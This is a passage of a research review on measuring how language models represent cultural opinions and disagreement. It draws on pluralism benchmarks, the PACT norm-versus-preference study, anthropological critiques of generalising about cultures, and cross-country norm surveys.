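To find out which viewpoints exist and which ones models cover, the researchers recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions about politics, religion, family, work and similar subjects. For each question, participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' responses represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as a viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating of that response was at least 4.

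| | Every viewpoint counts equally | Viewpoints count by number of holders |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3, the highest scorer | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| A response that covers one viewpoint | 0.17 | 0.52 (the largest viewpoint) |
| Viewpoints that at least one model covered | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The weighted scores are surprisingly low. A response that satisfied only the people with the most common viewpoint would have scored higher than seven of the eight models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may be noisier in large groups, because people who share a viewpoint don't always agree about whether a response represents it.

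The viewpoints themselves are also uncertain. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm divided them into seven or eight groups on average. The largest group contained about half the people, so the others had only about four each. Whether a model "covers" a minority viewpoint therefore often depends on the ratings of a few people.

The models date from 2025 or earlier and the participants were all American, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models cover opinion in other countries, such as Kenya. Wu and Bodhwani found no country-level work that would provide better evidence.

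A model can also seem neutral without covering many viewpoints, by giving one centrist answer that leaves out everyone else. On the 15 questions that overlapped with an earlier study of political slant, Americans tended to see models with higher OvertonScores as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. The comparison included only seven models, so the correlation could easily be chance.

Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the resulting scores and the human ones. But in each test they replaced the human ratings of only one model and kept those of the other seven, which makes a high correlation likely. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. The automated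 version therefore seems too unreliable to rank models without human ratings.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage differently. The study broke the comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads into single claims and checked how many a model's response covered. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. If models flag disagreement in the same way, users who reveal a belief will hear less about people who disagree with them.

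In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, a 2026 study of clinical decisions, average coverage was 0.86, more than twice the average in the American study. But a response only had to mention the values in favour of each choice, whereas in the American study Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked people whether they felt represented. The gap suggests that a model can mention a position without describing it in a way its holders would accept.

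A response that lists more views can be worse if the model invented some of them, so Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with *validity*, the share of the views in a response that people support. If people hold four views and a model lists five, of which three are real, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. They also warn that a model amplifies stereotypes when it invents differences between groups that answer alike.

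### Which views exist and how common they are

The response "Some people here say yes and others say no" is true of both Q1 and Q2, and it could get full coverage on both if the 8% on Q1 count as reasonable. Weighting the viewpoints does not change this, because a response that represents all of them scores 1.0 whatever the weights. The weighted score drops when a model leaves out a common view, but not when it makes a rare view sound common.

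A peer reviewer of the Reddit benchmark made a related objection, that Mundada and colleagues mostly measured whether views were present, not how common they were. When the researchers did ask models to rank opinions by popularity, the rankings were inaccurate. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, another 2026 benchmark, measures both. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), the benchmark compares models' book reviews with an equally large sample of human ones, checking which perspectives appear and how the two distributions differ.

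When a model says that a culture is divided, it should name the competing answers and say roughly how many people give each. If there is no survey data on the question, the model can still describe the disagreement, but it should say that the numbers are unknown. The model's own uncertainty is not a substitute for this information, because it may not reflect disagreement among people.

### What developers ask of their models

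OpenAI's *Model Spec* publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, OpenAI encouraged models to answer "politically or culturally sensitive questions" thoughtfully and without promoting an agenda. That rules out taking sides, but it doesn't specify when a model should mention that people disagree.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values. One of them is care, which includes "following relevant social and professional norms", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also added a default on following relevant social norms and another on supporting human agency, which means strengthening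 people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Following relevant norms is good guidance for Q1. For Q3, the model has to know which district's norm is relevant. For Q4, a model that follows what people expect of each other could help sustain a mistaken belief. The default on human agency seems more useful for these questions, because users can't choose between positions if they don't know that people disagree.

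Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. It complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Similarly, an example about a culture in which 92% of people agree would teach a model little about how to answer when the split is 65–35.

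Meta's goal that Llama 4 should be able to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue", quoted by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, comes closer to a rule about flagging disagreement. Yet Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly lower on their benchmark than the older Llama 3.3, 0.384 against 0.397. The difference is too small to show that Meta's efforts backfired, but there is no evidence here that they helped. "Both sides" also suits a yes-or-no question better than the gun-control question, on which people held six viewpoints.

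Models don't always behave the way their developers' documents say they should. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, which describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude but acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals.

A model's behaviour can also depend on the task. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested language models on questions without a consensus. The models gave balanced responses when they answered the questions, but took definite positions when they judged other answers, favouring vegetarianism and watching sport on television, for example. A developer who uses such a model to grade another model's answers could therefore unintentionally penalize one side of a dispute.

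### Objections to flagging

**A flag can create false balance.** If a model answers Q1 with "opinions differ", a visitor may think the country is evenly split when 92% of people agree. Some of the 8% may not be dissenters. If a tenth of respondents ticked boxes at random, 5% would say no even though everyone agreed. This is a strong objection to flags without numbers, but a model can avoid suggesting an even split by saying "about nine in ten say yes". A model should still mention a small minority if its members live together or share a religion, because a visitor to their neighbourhood might meet nobody else.

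People also complain that hedged answers are useless. A guest at the door has to decide whether to take off her shoes, and a paragraph about diverse perspectives doesn't help her. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that training models to be helpful already shifts them towards longer responses that combine several possible answers, so an extra flag might only add to the length. The model should give the advice first and keep the flag to one sentence. On a question like Q2, the division can be the reason for the advice, as in "Hosts are divided on this, so ask."

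Any threshold will treat nearly identical questions differently. If a model flags every question with less than 70% agreement, it will flag one with 69% but not one with 71%. Considering how much harm errors would do narrows the range of sensible thresholds but can't remove this abrupt change. A model can largely avoid it by stating the percentage who agree in every answer and varying the wording gradually, from "nearly everyone" to "most people" to "people are divided". Users can then apply their own standards, which may be stricter when writing a wedding speech than when choosing a snack.

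The hardest objection to answer is that surveys miss people who are afraid to speak. Suppose 30% of a population reject a norm but only a quarter of them dare to say so. The survey will record 7.5% dissent, which looks almost exactly like Q1, and the model will fail to flag the division. A list experiment can help check for this. The one in Saudi Arabia gave little sign of hidden views, but that does not show that people answer freely on other subjects or under other governments. Where dissent is dangerous, a model should say that 92% gave this answer *in a survey* and that some people may have hidden their views, but it has no basis for guessing how many.

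Flagging a division can also make a settled norm look open. In a country where everyone knows that dinner guests bring a gift, half the population might still find the custom tiresome. A survey on whether the custom is good would then show an even split. A visitor who asks whether to bring a gift should be told yes, because nobody disputes that hosts expect one, and reporting the split would mislead him. A model should flag a division only when it concerns the question the user asked, as it would if a reporter asked whether people like the custom.

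### Part of the description or a caveat?

On the distributed view, a flag is part of the description of a culture, so an answer to Q3 that leaves out the districts is incomplete. The sentence for Q2 is also incomplete, because it gives the size of the division but not who is on each side or what else they disagree about.

On the shared view, saying that a culture is divided is a caveat that the culture may have no answer to the question or, in cultural consensus theory, that the evidence for an answer is weak. The model need not identify the dissenters.

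The choice affects what a model may leave out of a short answer. A short description can omit a caveat about a few uncertain answers and still describe the culture correctly. But if the division is part of the culture, a short answer to Q3 has to cover both the north and the south, even if that means leaving out the national figure.

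## What should a model do when a user dissents from his or her own culture?

Suppose a nurse has been offered a job abroad and asks a language model whether to take it. In her country, 70% of adults say grown children should live near their ageing parents. She tells the model she doesn't share this view but worries about her parents. Even a perfect description of her culture would not determine what the model should tell her.

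A model that uses the survey to advise the nurse makes two inferences, and either can be wrong. The first is that she shares the majority view. The model could reasonably guess this before she says anything about her values. Once she has said she disagrees, the 70% figure is no longer evidence about her opinion, though it is still evidence about her relatives' opinions.

The second inference is from a value to a decision. Even if the nurse agreed with the majority, she might also believe that she should pay for her father's operation, which only the foreign salary would cover. Yao and colleagues found that people's general ranking of values barely helped predict which value they put first in a concrete case.

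The survey therefore mainly helps her predict the consequences of moving. The model can tell her that many parents in her country would be upset by the move and that relatives may criticise her. It can then ask about things the survey doesn't cover, such as her parents' health and whether her brother lives nearby. If her parents planned their old age around having her close, she has a reason to hesitate, but that reason would be just as good in a country where only 10% of people shared their expectation.

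### How models choose between a norm and a preference

Borah and colleagues built a benchmark called PACT to test what models do when a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference. They took 6,640 situations from NormAd and from CultureAtlas, a collection of cultural knowledge drawn from Wikipedia. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a plausible preference that conflicts with the norm. At a dinner in India, for example, the norm is to wait for the host, but the guest would rather start while the food is hot.

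Every situation has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country sets the norm. The researchers varied the age and gender of both people and whether the actor came from the same country, a nearby one or a distant one, which gave 318,720 versions. They also varied whether only the actor, only the receiver or both preferred to depart from the norm. The model had to choose between following the culture and allowing the preference.

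Models from different developers gave very different advice:

| Model | Allowed the preference, CultureAtlas situations | Allowed the preference, NormAd situations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 23.8% | 2.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.2% | 20.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The broad ranking is more trustworthy than the exact rates, because Borah and colleagues also report 74–78% for Llama in a comparison of prompts with and without the people's age and gender. The models are also small, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. But the models can disagree sharply. In one situation, a dinner guest in Korea could accept a cigarette and smoke with the group or politely decline. Qwen allowed the guest to decline every time, and Mistral never did.

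Four of the results bear directly on dissenters.

On average, models allowed the preference least often when the actor and receiver came from the same country (about 12% of cases, compared with up to 17% when the actor was a foreigner). This is partly reasonable, because hosts forgive foreigners for mistakes they would hold against a neighbour. But a person who rejects a custom at home is then more likely to be told to follow it than a visitor who rejects the same custom.

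The reason for a preference had little effect on whether models allowed it. They allowed 23.5% of preferences based on serious reasons, such as health, safety or privacy, and 24.4% of those based on minor convenience. The researchers sorted the reasons by keyword, so some are probably in the wrong group, and serious reasons may have come up more often where the norm was also serious. Even so, one would hope that models would allow preferences with serious reasons noticeably more often.

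Models often upheld a norm that neither person wanted. In a separate test of larger models, they allowed the actor to ignore the norm in 1.9% of cases when the receiver favoured it, and in 26.2% when both people wanted to ignore it.

Country made more difference than age or gender. Models most readily allowed personal preferences to override norms in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and least readily in much of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. For Llama, the five most permissive settings were Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and the five strictest were Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Part of the difference comes from the situations, because a norm about tipping is easier to set aside than one about religious dress. Borah and colleagues warn that the rest may reflect stereotypes in the training data. If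 so, the nurse would get more encouragement to make up her own mind as an Australian than as a Bangladeshi, whatever she told the model about herself.

### What people chose in the same situations

Borah and colleagues surveyed 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using 63 of the NormAd situations. Participants said what they would do as the actor and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The researchers report 4,098 valid judgments but do not explain why this exceeds 2,800, the total if each participant gave two answers on seven situations.

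| Where the situation was set | Would follow the norm themselves | Thought following it was appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| A nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| A distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

People often dissent from their own culture, at least on everyday etiquette. Agreement, measured as the share of participants who chose the more common option, was lowest when people judged their own country. They said they would depart from their own country's norm about a third of the time. When asked about late-night coffee in Brazil, 80% of the Brazilians thought accepting it was appropriate, but only 20% would have accepted it.

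Borah and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes norms seem more negotiable. That may be right, but the situations set in participants' own countries covered only five countries, and the norms chosen for those countries may have been more disputable. One such norm was that Brazilians put friendship before the order of a queue, but at most 20% of Brazilian participants said they would. The groups also seem to have been very small, which inflates agreement. If five people each flipped a coin, the more common result would make up 69% of the flips on average.

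The models were better at matching the majority's choice than the share of people who made it. Qwen matched the majority well on questions about personal choices, but how often it followed the norm differed from how often people did by an average of 16 percentage points. On questions about what is appropriate, the average difference was 21 or 22 points. When asked about giving up a bus seat in Argentina, 73% of participants said they would stay seated for comfort, but the models almost never chose that option.

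The models also predicted poorly which situations divided people. Borah and colleagues had each model answer as people from different countries and backgrounds, and checked whether its answers varied more where the participants disagreed more. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. Assigning a country also did not reliably bring the models' rates closer to people's. It brought Qwen and OLMo closer but moved DeepSeek further away.

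None of this shows what good advice would be, and the researchers do not treat the participants' answers as correct. PACT also leaves out compromises, which a sensible friend would often suggest. The guest in India could ask the host whether to start, and the nurse could go abroad for two years.

### Who gets to say what the culture values?

So far we have treated the nurse's culture as a fact (70% in favour) that she may accept or reject. Several anthropologists and philosophers object to the description itself, arguing that any single account of a culture tends to favour the members who have the power to define it.

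Lila Abu-Lughod's *Escribir contra la cultura* (2012), a Spanish translation of her 1991 essay "Writing Against Culture", criticises anthropologists for how they generalise about cultures. It describes culture as "the essential tool for making other", in the English wording quoted by Sheedy (2023) in *Lila Abu-Lughod*. Abu-Lughod argues that generalising is never neutral. When an anthropologist turns particular people's conversations into a statement about what "the Balinese" believe, their doubts, quarrels and conflicts of interest are left out. The resulting account looks uniform, coherent and timeless, and makes the people seem more different from the reader than they are.

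In her own fieldwork with Bedouin in Egypt, for example, she found two main ways of talking about death. Men spoke of God's will, while women performed ritual laments, and this difference helped to justify men's power over women. An ethnographer who reported only that these people accept death as God's will would have presented the men's version as everyone's.

Abu-Lughod's remedy is to write "ethnographies of the particular." She would describe how one man and his three wives live with polygamy and argue about it, instead of stating that their people are polygamous. She meant such accounts to complement other kinds of anthropology, not replace them. A model can hardly avoid generalising when it answers questions about whole countries, but when it advises a single user, it can do much of what she recommends by asking about that user's family.

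The same essay discusses people whose national or cultural identity is mixed because of migration, foreign education or parentage. The nurse may well be one of them ten years after she moves. If so, telling a model to answer like someone from her home country would misdescribe her, and so would telling it to answer like someone from the country she moved to.

Narayan (1998), in *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History*, extends the objection to well-meant attempts at respecting difference. Feminists had learned not to treat privileged women's problems as every woman's, but some, in trying to take cultural differences seriously, replaced generalisations about all women with generalisations about the women of each culture. Developers could easily repeat this mistake if they correct a model's bias of treating every user as an American by giving it a stereotype for each culture, so that it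 treats every Kenyan user as the typical Kenyan.

In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin saw a tension between equality for women and the preservation of minority cultures. In a passage quoted by Philosophie InDebate, she argued that the more powerful men in most traditional cultures can "determine and articulate the group's beliefs, practices, and interests". Anyone deciding whether to give a group special rights should therefore consult its women as well as its elders. Suppose the leaders of the nurse's community say that families there look after their own. They may be right, but they leave out that daughters do most of the looking after.

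Consulting women does not fully remove the difficulty. Okin later acknowledged her critics' question about women, especially older ones, who accept a subordinate position without complaint and help pass it on. The nurse's grandmother might defend the custom more firmly than any man in the family. A model has no good reason to dismiss the grandmother's view as conditioning, but it cannot assume that she speaks for the nurse.

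Benhabib (2018), in *The Claims of Culture*, rejects the assumption that cultures are clearly defined wholes. She argues that cultures contain conflicts over their own boundaries. Someone defending a custom, for example, may say that a person who moves away from her parents no longer belongs to the culture. If a model accepts that definition, it will count every dissenter as an outsider and treat the culture as unanimous.

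### The case for taking shared norms seriously

These arguments could lead a developer to conclude that models should ignore culture and deal only with individuals. There are two good replies.

Communities have an interest in being understood on their own terms. In *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, Volpp criticises those who set feminism against multiculturalism for assuming that minority women are victims of their cultures. She argues that this assumption makes the subordination of women look like a feature of only some cultures, and hides the ways in which women act for themselves within patriarchy. In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, Bhabha notes that liberals who see minorities this way end up sounding like the patriarchal elders they oppose, since both treat the culture as fixed.

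So a model could fail the nurse by congratulating her on escaping. She said she disagreed with a norm, not that she despised the people who hold it. She may want to explain her decision to her parents in terms they respect, for example by describing the money she sends home as a way of caring for them. The model can help her do that only if it understands why they value having her near.

The other reply is that if a developer removes the user's culture from the advice, the model's default values still shape it. "Do what makes you happy" is itself a norm, and it is more familiar in some countries than in others. When Durmus and colleagues named no country, their model leaned towards American and other mostly Western answers. PACT shows that defaults also differ between developers. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant made Llama more willing to allow preferences and Mistral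 less willing.

Both replies support telling the nurse about the norm and the reasons people give for it. Neither supports telling her to obey it.

### Who could authorise a model to speak for a culture?

The problem is harder when the model's answer will be treated as the community's own, as with the official who wanted to record "the Kenyan community's position" on elder care. Speaking for a community in this way requires authorisation and accountability, which none of the four targets provides.

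Although the modal answer somewhat resembles an election result, people who answer a survey agree only to an interview. They don't appoint a spokesman, and the minority hasn't accepted any rule that lets the majority speak for it. The response distribution counts the minority but doesn't provide a position. The consensus key is the least suitable of the four because it makes a minority with firm views look ill-informed. Flagging a question as contested requires the least authority because it doesn't attribute a single position to the community, though somebody still has to choose which divisions to mention.

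A model's authority to speak for a culture would have to come from people. A government can speak for a state, but a culture may cross borders, and some governments punish dissent. Community leaders know more about the culture, but Parekh's *Varied Moral World* summarises Okin as warning that the self-proclaimed leaders of minority cultures are almost always male and should not be their only spokesmen. An elected council with a mandate from its members could perhaps approve a particular statement and later withdraw it. The model would then be passing on the council's words and should name the council. An honest answer to the official would summarise what surveys show and list organisations to ask, without taking a position in the community's name.

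Developers have asked the public how models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 American adults vote on rules for a chatbot and propose their own. The researchers then trained a model on rules that had support across opinion groups. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to compare possible replies to questions about values and used the results to reconsider parts of its Model Spec.

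Asking a sample of people is better than asking nobody, but the companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Selecting rules with broad support also tends to leave out whatever people disagreed about most. It would be well worth asking a similar sample of Kenyans how they want models to describe Kenya, but that group could not give a model permission to speak for the Kenyans who were outvoted.

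## How well do current models do, and can the tests be trusted?

A model can tell the nurse how her relatives will probably react only if it has learned what people in her country think, and it can flag the division on Q3 only if it has learned that the north and the south disagree. The same models do well on some tests of this knowledge and badly on others. The bad results are due partly to the models and partly to how the tests work.

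### Agreement within a country

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied cultural consensus theory to both people and language models. They used World Values Survey answers from people in ten countries to 146 questions in 12 domains, such as religion, migration and corruption. They grouped the countries by how likely two randomly chosen residents are to belong to different ethnic groups, calling five "single-culture" (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands) and five "multi-culture" (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States).

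Ten models then answered the same questions as someone from each country. The researchers worded the request in six ways, which gave them 60 sets of answers per country. For each country and domain, they ran one consensus analysis on the people and another on the models, and compared the results with two measures:

- *Consensus consistency* is the share of questions on which the models' answer key matches the people's. Each key is an average of the answers that gives competent respondents more weight, rounded to the nearest option.
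- *Difference in variance* is the share of variance that the first factor explains among the models, minus the share it explains among the people. A positive number means that the models agree with each other more than people do.

They describe three patterns, which show up most clearly in these domains:

| Domain | Countries | Questions on which the keys match | Difference in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
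| Corruption | single-culture | 88% | +0.121 |
| Corruption | multi-culture | 80% | +0.228 |
| Science and technology | single-culture | 48% | +0.150 |
| Science and technology | multi-culture | 36% | +0.202 |
| Happiness | single-culture | 36% | −0.305 |
| Happiness | multi-culture | 44% | −0.031 |

On corruption, the models mostly had the right answers but agreed with each other more than people did. On science and technology, they also agreed too much, but mostly on the wrong answers. On happiness in single-culture countries, they agreed much less than people did.

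The models agreed too much in 18 of the 24 combinations of domain and country group. On ethical values and norms, however, they agreed less than people did in both groups of countries, and the keys matched on only 34% of questions in multi-culture countries and 50% in single-culture ones.

These results are hard to interpret, mainly because ten models under six prompts are not a population. Pothugunta and Lalor set the temperature to 0, so each model always gave its most probable answer. If all ten models had learned the exact percentages for the four example questions, each would still answer yes to Q2 every time, and the 60 sets of answers would be identical. The analysis would show far more agreement than exists among the 1,000 adults, even though every model had correctly learned that 45% of them say no.

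The theory also requires the 60 sets to be independent, which they are not. Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, and each model appears six times. The sets may agree because the models learned from similar text or because a change of wording made no difference to a model.

The contrast between corruption and science depends partly on the answer scales. The corruption questions have four options and the science questions have ten, but the keys have to match exactly on both. If the people average 7.4 on a science question and the models average 7.6, the keys are 7 and 8, and the question counts as a mismatch.

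Only five questions are also listed for each of the three domains. With five questions, the first factor explains at least a quarter of the variance even if everyone answers at random, and chance raises that share more among 60 sets of answers than in a much larger national sample. Some of the models' extra agreement may therefore come from the small number of answer sets.

The happiness result has a simpler problem. The listed questions are about how often a family went without food, medicine, a cash income or safe shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. Most people in Japan or Germany presumably answer "never", and they agree because they are well off, not because they share values. The models' answers are therefore wrong about how common hardship is. Pothugunta and Lalor found the worst fit among the smallest models, especially in this domain, so a few weak models may account for much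 of the error.

Pothugunta and Lalor also analysed people and models together, and some models scored as more competent than the average person. This is expected of a model that usually gives the typical answer, since most people give a different answer to some questions. They rightly warn that a high score does not mean better cultural knowledge.

### Differences between societies

The best evidence on what recent models know about differences between societies comes from Eriksson and colleagues. Their benchmark, the Global Study of Everyday Norms, covers 15 behaviours in 10 situations, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. People rated each combination from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating of each combination in each of 90 societies, and repeated every request five times.

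| Model | Size of differences between societies, as a share of the measured size | Correlation across societies, for one scenario | Correlation across scenarios, within one society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

By the measure in the last column, the models are very good at identifying which behaviours people in a given society accept. But this takes little knowledge of that society, because people in most places think, for example, that laughter is more appropriate at a party than at a funeral.

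The correlation across societies is a harder test. It measures how well the model predicts which societies mind a given scenario more, such as arguing at a party. A correlation of 0.23 to 0.33 means that the estimates account for only about 5–11% of the variation between societies. The models also underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. Within each society, however, their ratings of different scenarios were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people's, so a general tendency to avoid extreme ratings doesn't explain the underestimate.

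The models did much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Accuracy was higher for behaviours that people might object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in these behaviours, so models have more text to learn from. This explanation is still a guess, because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

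Asking in the local language helped a little. In 16 societies it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and brought the differences closer to their real size, though still too small. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the measured differences between the two countries in either Arabic or English. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States.

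The models did no better when Eriksson and colleagues asked them how norms in 26 societies had changed over about 20 years. The researchers compared the answers with an earlier survey. Guessing that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have given the right direction of change for 56% of scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 65%, and the other three models did worse than the guess.

The human data don't come from representative samples. Students made up 70% of participants in the average society, and the average age was 28. But the survey's results for belief in God, gender equality and freedom of choice correlate at 0.73 to 0.85 with those of representative surveys. Asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its score. Correcting for the small number of ratings per scenario raised the models' correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The sample therefore seems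 unlikely to explain most of the models' failure.

Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to a society's average ratings than the ratings of 82% of its members were. For GPT-5.4, the figure was 46%. This comparison needs care because the members were giving their own opinions, not trying to guess the average.

All of these figures concern averages, so they do not show whether the models know how much the members of a society agree.

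### Flattening and caricature

*Flattening* makes groups seem more alike than they are, and *caricature* exaggerates their differences. Eriksson and colleagues found flattening, as did *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), in which models placed all countries close together near the middle of most value dimensions. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) found something closer to caricature. When models adapted a dish to different countries, their recipes usually diverged more than human ones did, but the divergence did not correlate with the cultural distance between the countries.

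A model that always gives the most common answer in the country it is playing can both exaggerate and erase differences between countries. If 57% of people say yes in one country and 43% in another, the model will answer yes for the first and no for the second, turning a gap of 14 percentage points into one of 100. If the shares are 92% and 55%, it will answer yes for both, and the gap of 37 points will disappear.

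In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that distinguishes flattening from caricature. For each question, they average the response distributions of all the countries and use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to calculate how far each country's distribution is from that average. They do this for simulated and real people, then divide the simulated result by the real one. A score of 100% means the simulated differences between countries are as large as the real ones, a lower score means flattening, and a higher score means caricature.

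The researchers had four open models simulate 300 people per country on six questions from the World Values Survey, with six countries, and on a 50-item personality test, with three. They described the simulated people in three ways:

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the country where the person was born and lives | 184–501% |
| A short persona, expanded into a profile for that country | 44–99% |
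| A detailed profile with personality, beliefs and lifestyle | 14–59% |

The same models therefore caricatured countries under one prompt and flattened them under another. When the prompt specifies only a country, a model may give nearly the same answer for all 300 people, which would produce the exaggeration described above. The flattening is at least partly due to how the detailed profiles were built. Their traits came from one fixed list regardless of country, so Kenyans and Germans received similar personalities, as Chae and colleagues acknowledge.

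The percentages look more extreme than the errors they describe, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the differences between countries. When Chae and colleagues shrank the real differences by a fifth, the score on the World Values Survey questions fell to 62%. If the score follows the square, 14% means the differences are a bit over a third of their real size, and 501% means they are a bit more than twice as large. The results from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, with differences at 43–49% of their real size, would give a score of about 18–24%.

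**The usual scores hide both errors.** The detailed profiles had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from each country's real answers in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, yet they flattened differences most in all eight. This is because the countries' real answers to these questions are fairly similar compared with the models' errors. Replacing every country's answers to the six values questions with the average of all six countries would erase every difference between them, but the error would be only about 0.022, compared with 0.085 for the best of the 12 simulations on those questions.

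As Chae and colleagues point out, their score measures the size of the differences between countries but not their direction. A model that swapped Kenya and Germany could therefore get 100%.

Training on survey data can make flattening worse. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six fairly small models on answers from the World Values Survey and had them play people from 14 countries. They measured *alignment*, how closely a simulated person's answers matched the survey answers for the same profile, and *diversity*, how much simulated people from different countries differed. Training raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. But diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 in every model, while real people scored 37.9. One version of Gemma-2 scored 0.5, so it gave almost the same answers whoever it was playing.

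After training, the models chose the most common human answer more often than people did. People used 3.61 different options per question on average, and the trained models used little more than one.

Some of this loss results from how the alignment score works. The score rewards a model for guessing one person's answer, so on a yes-or-no question like Q2, it rewards always giving the most common answer. Even a perfect guesser with limited information would give less varied answers than real people do. But this can't account for a score of 0.5, because people's answers differ by country and a good guesser would use those differences.

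### Which countries resemble each other

A model might identify which countries are alike even if it gets their percentages wrong. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025), a position paper, argued for testing this kind of broader knowledge, including awareness of how cultures vary, as well as separate facts. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tests eight models for such knowledge across nine domains and 170 countries.

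MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), a university's summary of the work, explains the method. The researchers ask a model the same question about every country, such as what its currency is, and read off the probability of each possible answer. From these they calculate how similar each pair of countries is, which gives a map of the countries that the model treats as alike. Two numbers describe the map. *Effective rank* is roughly the number of distinct patterns of answers, and the *spectral gap ratio* shows how far countries share them. Together they sort domains into four types:

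| | Countries share the patterns | Countries share little, or form separate blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Few patterns | house numbers | religion |
| Many patterns | food | currency |

For comparison, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected the answers to vary between countries. The models treated food like currency, as if each country had its own. The researchers conclude that models learn national foods as separate stereotypes and miss the ingredients and habits that neighbouring countries share. Newer models trained to follow instructions came closer to the human pattern than older ones, but size helped little, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama did better than the 70-billion one.

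The new measure also seems to have some practical value. The researchers set up 1,200 conversations in which six models recommended recipes to simulated users based on ten volunteers. Llama models, which had done well on the map, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes than Gemma models, which had done well on an older test of facts. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample without knowing which model had written each response. Their rankings agreed with the automated judge's, but they still found the recipes repetitive and shallow.

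This is weaker evidence about values than it may appear. The domains are mostly matters of fact, and each country is a single point on the map, which leaves out disagreement among its people. The models were compared with what 80 people expected, and those expectations could be wrong in the same way that perceived norms can be. Those people also ranked national dishes near currency, so the models' results for food partly agree with human judgment. The researchers tested only open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

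### When the format changes the answer

A score is useful only if it reflects something about the model that doesn't change when the researcher asks slightly differently. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind survey-based scores on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

**Stability** means that a model's apparent values don't depend on trivial features of the test. The researchers gave the models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversed the order of the options, and varied whether the models had to answer with an option's number or its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.114 is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. Listing "not at all important" first could therefore shift a model's answer by more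 than the typical difference between countries.

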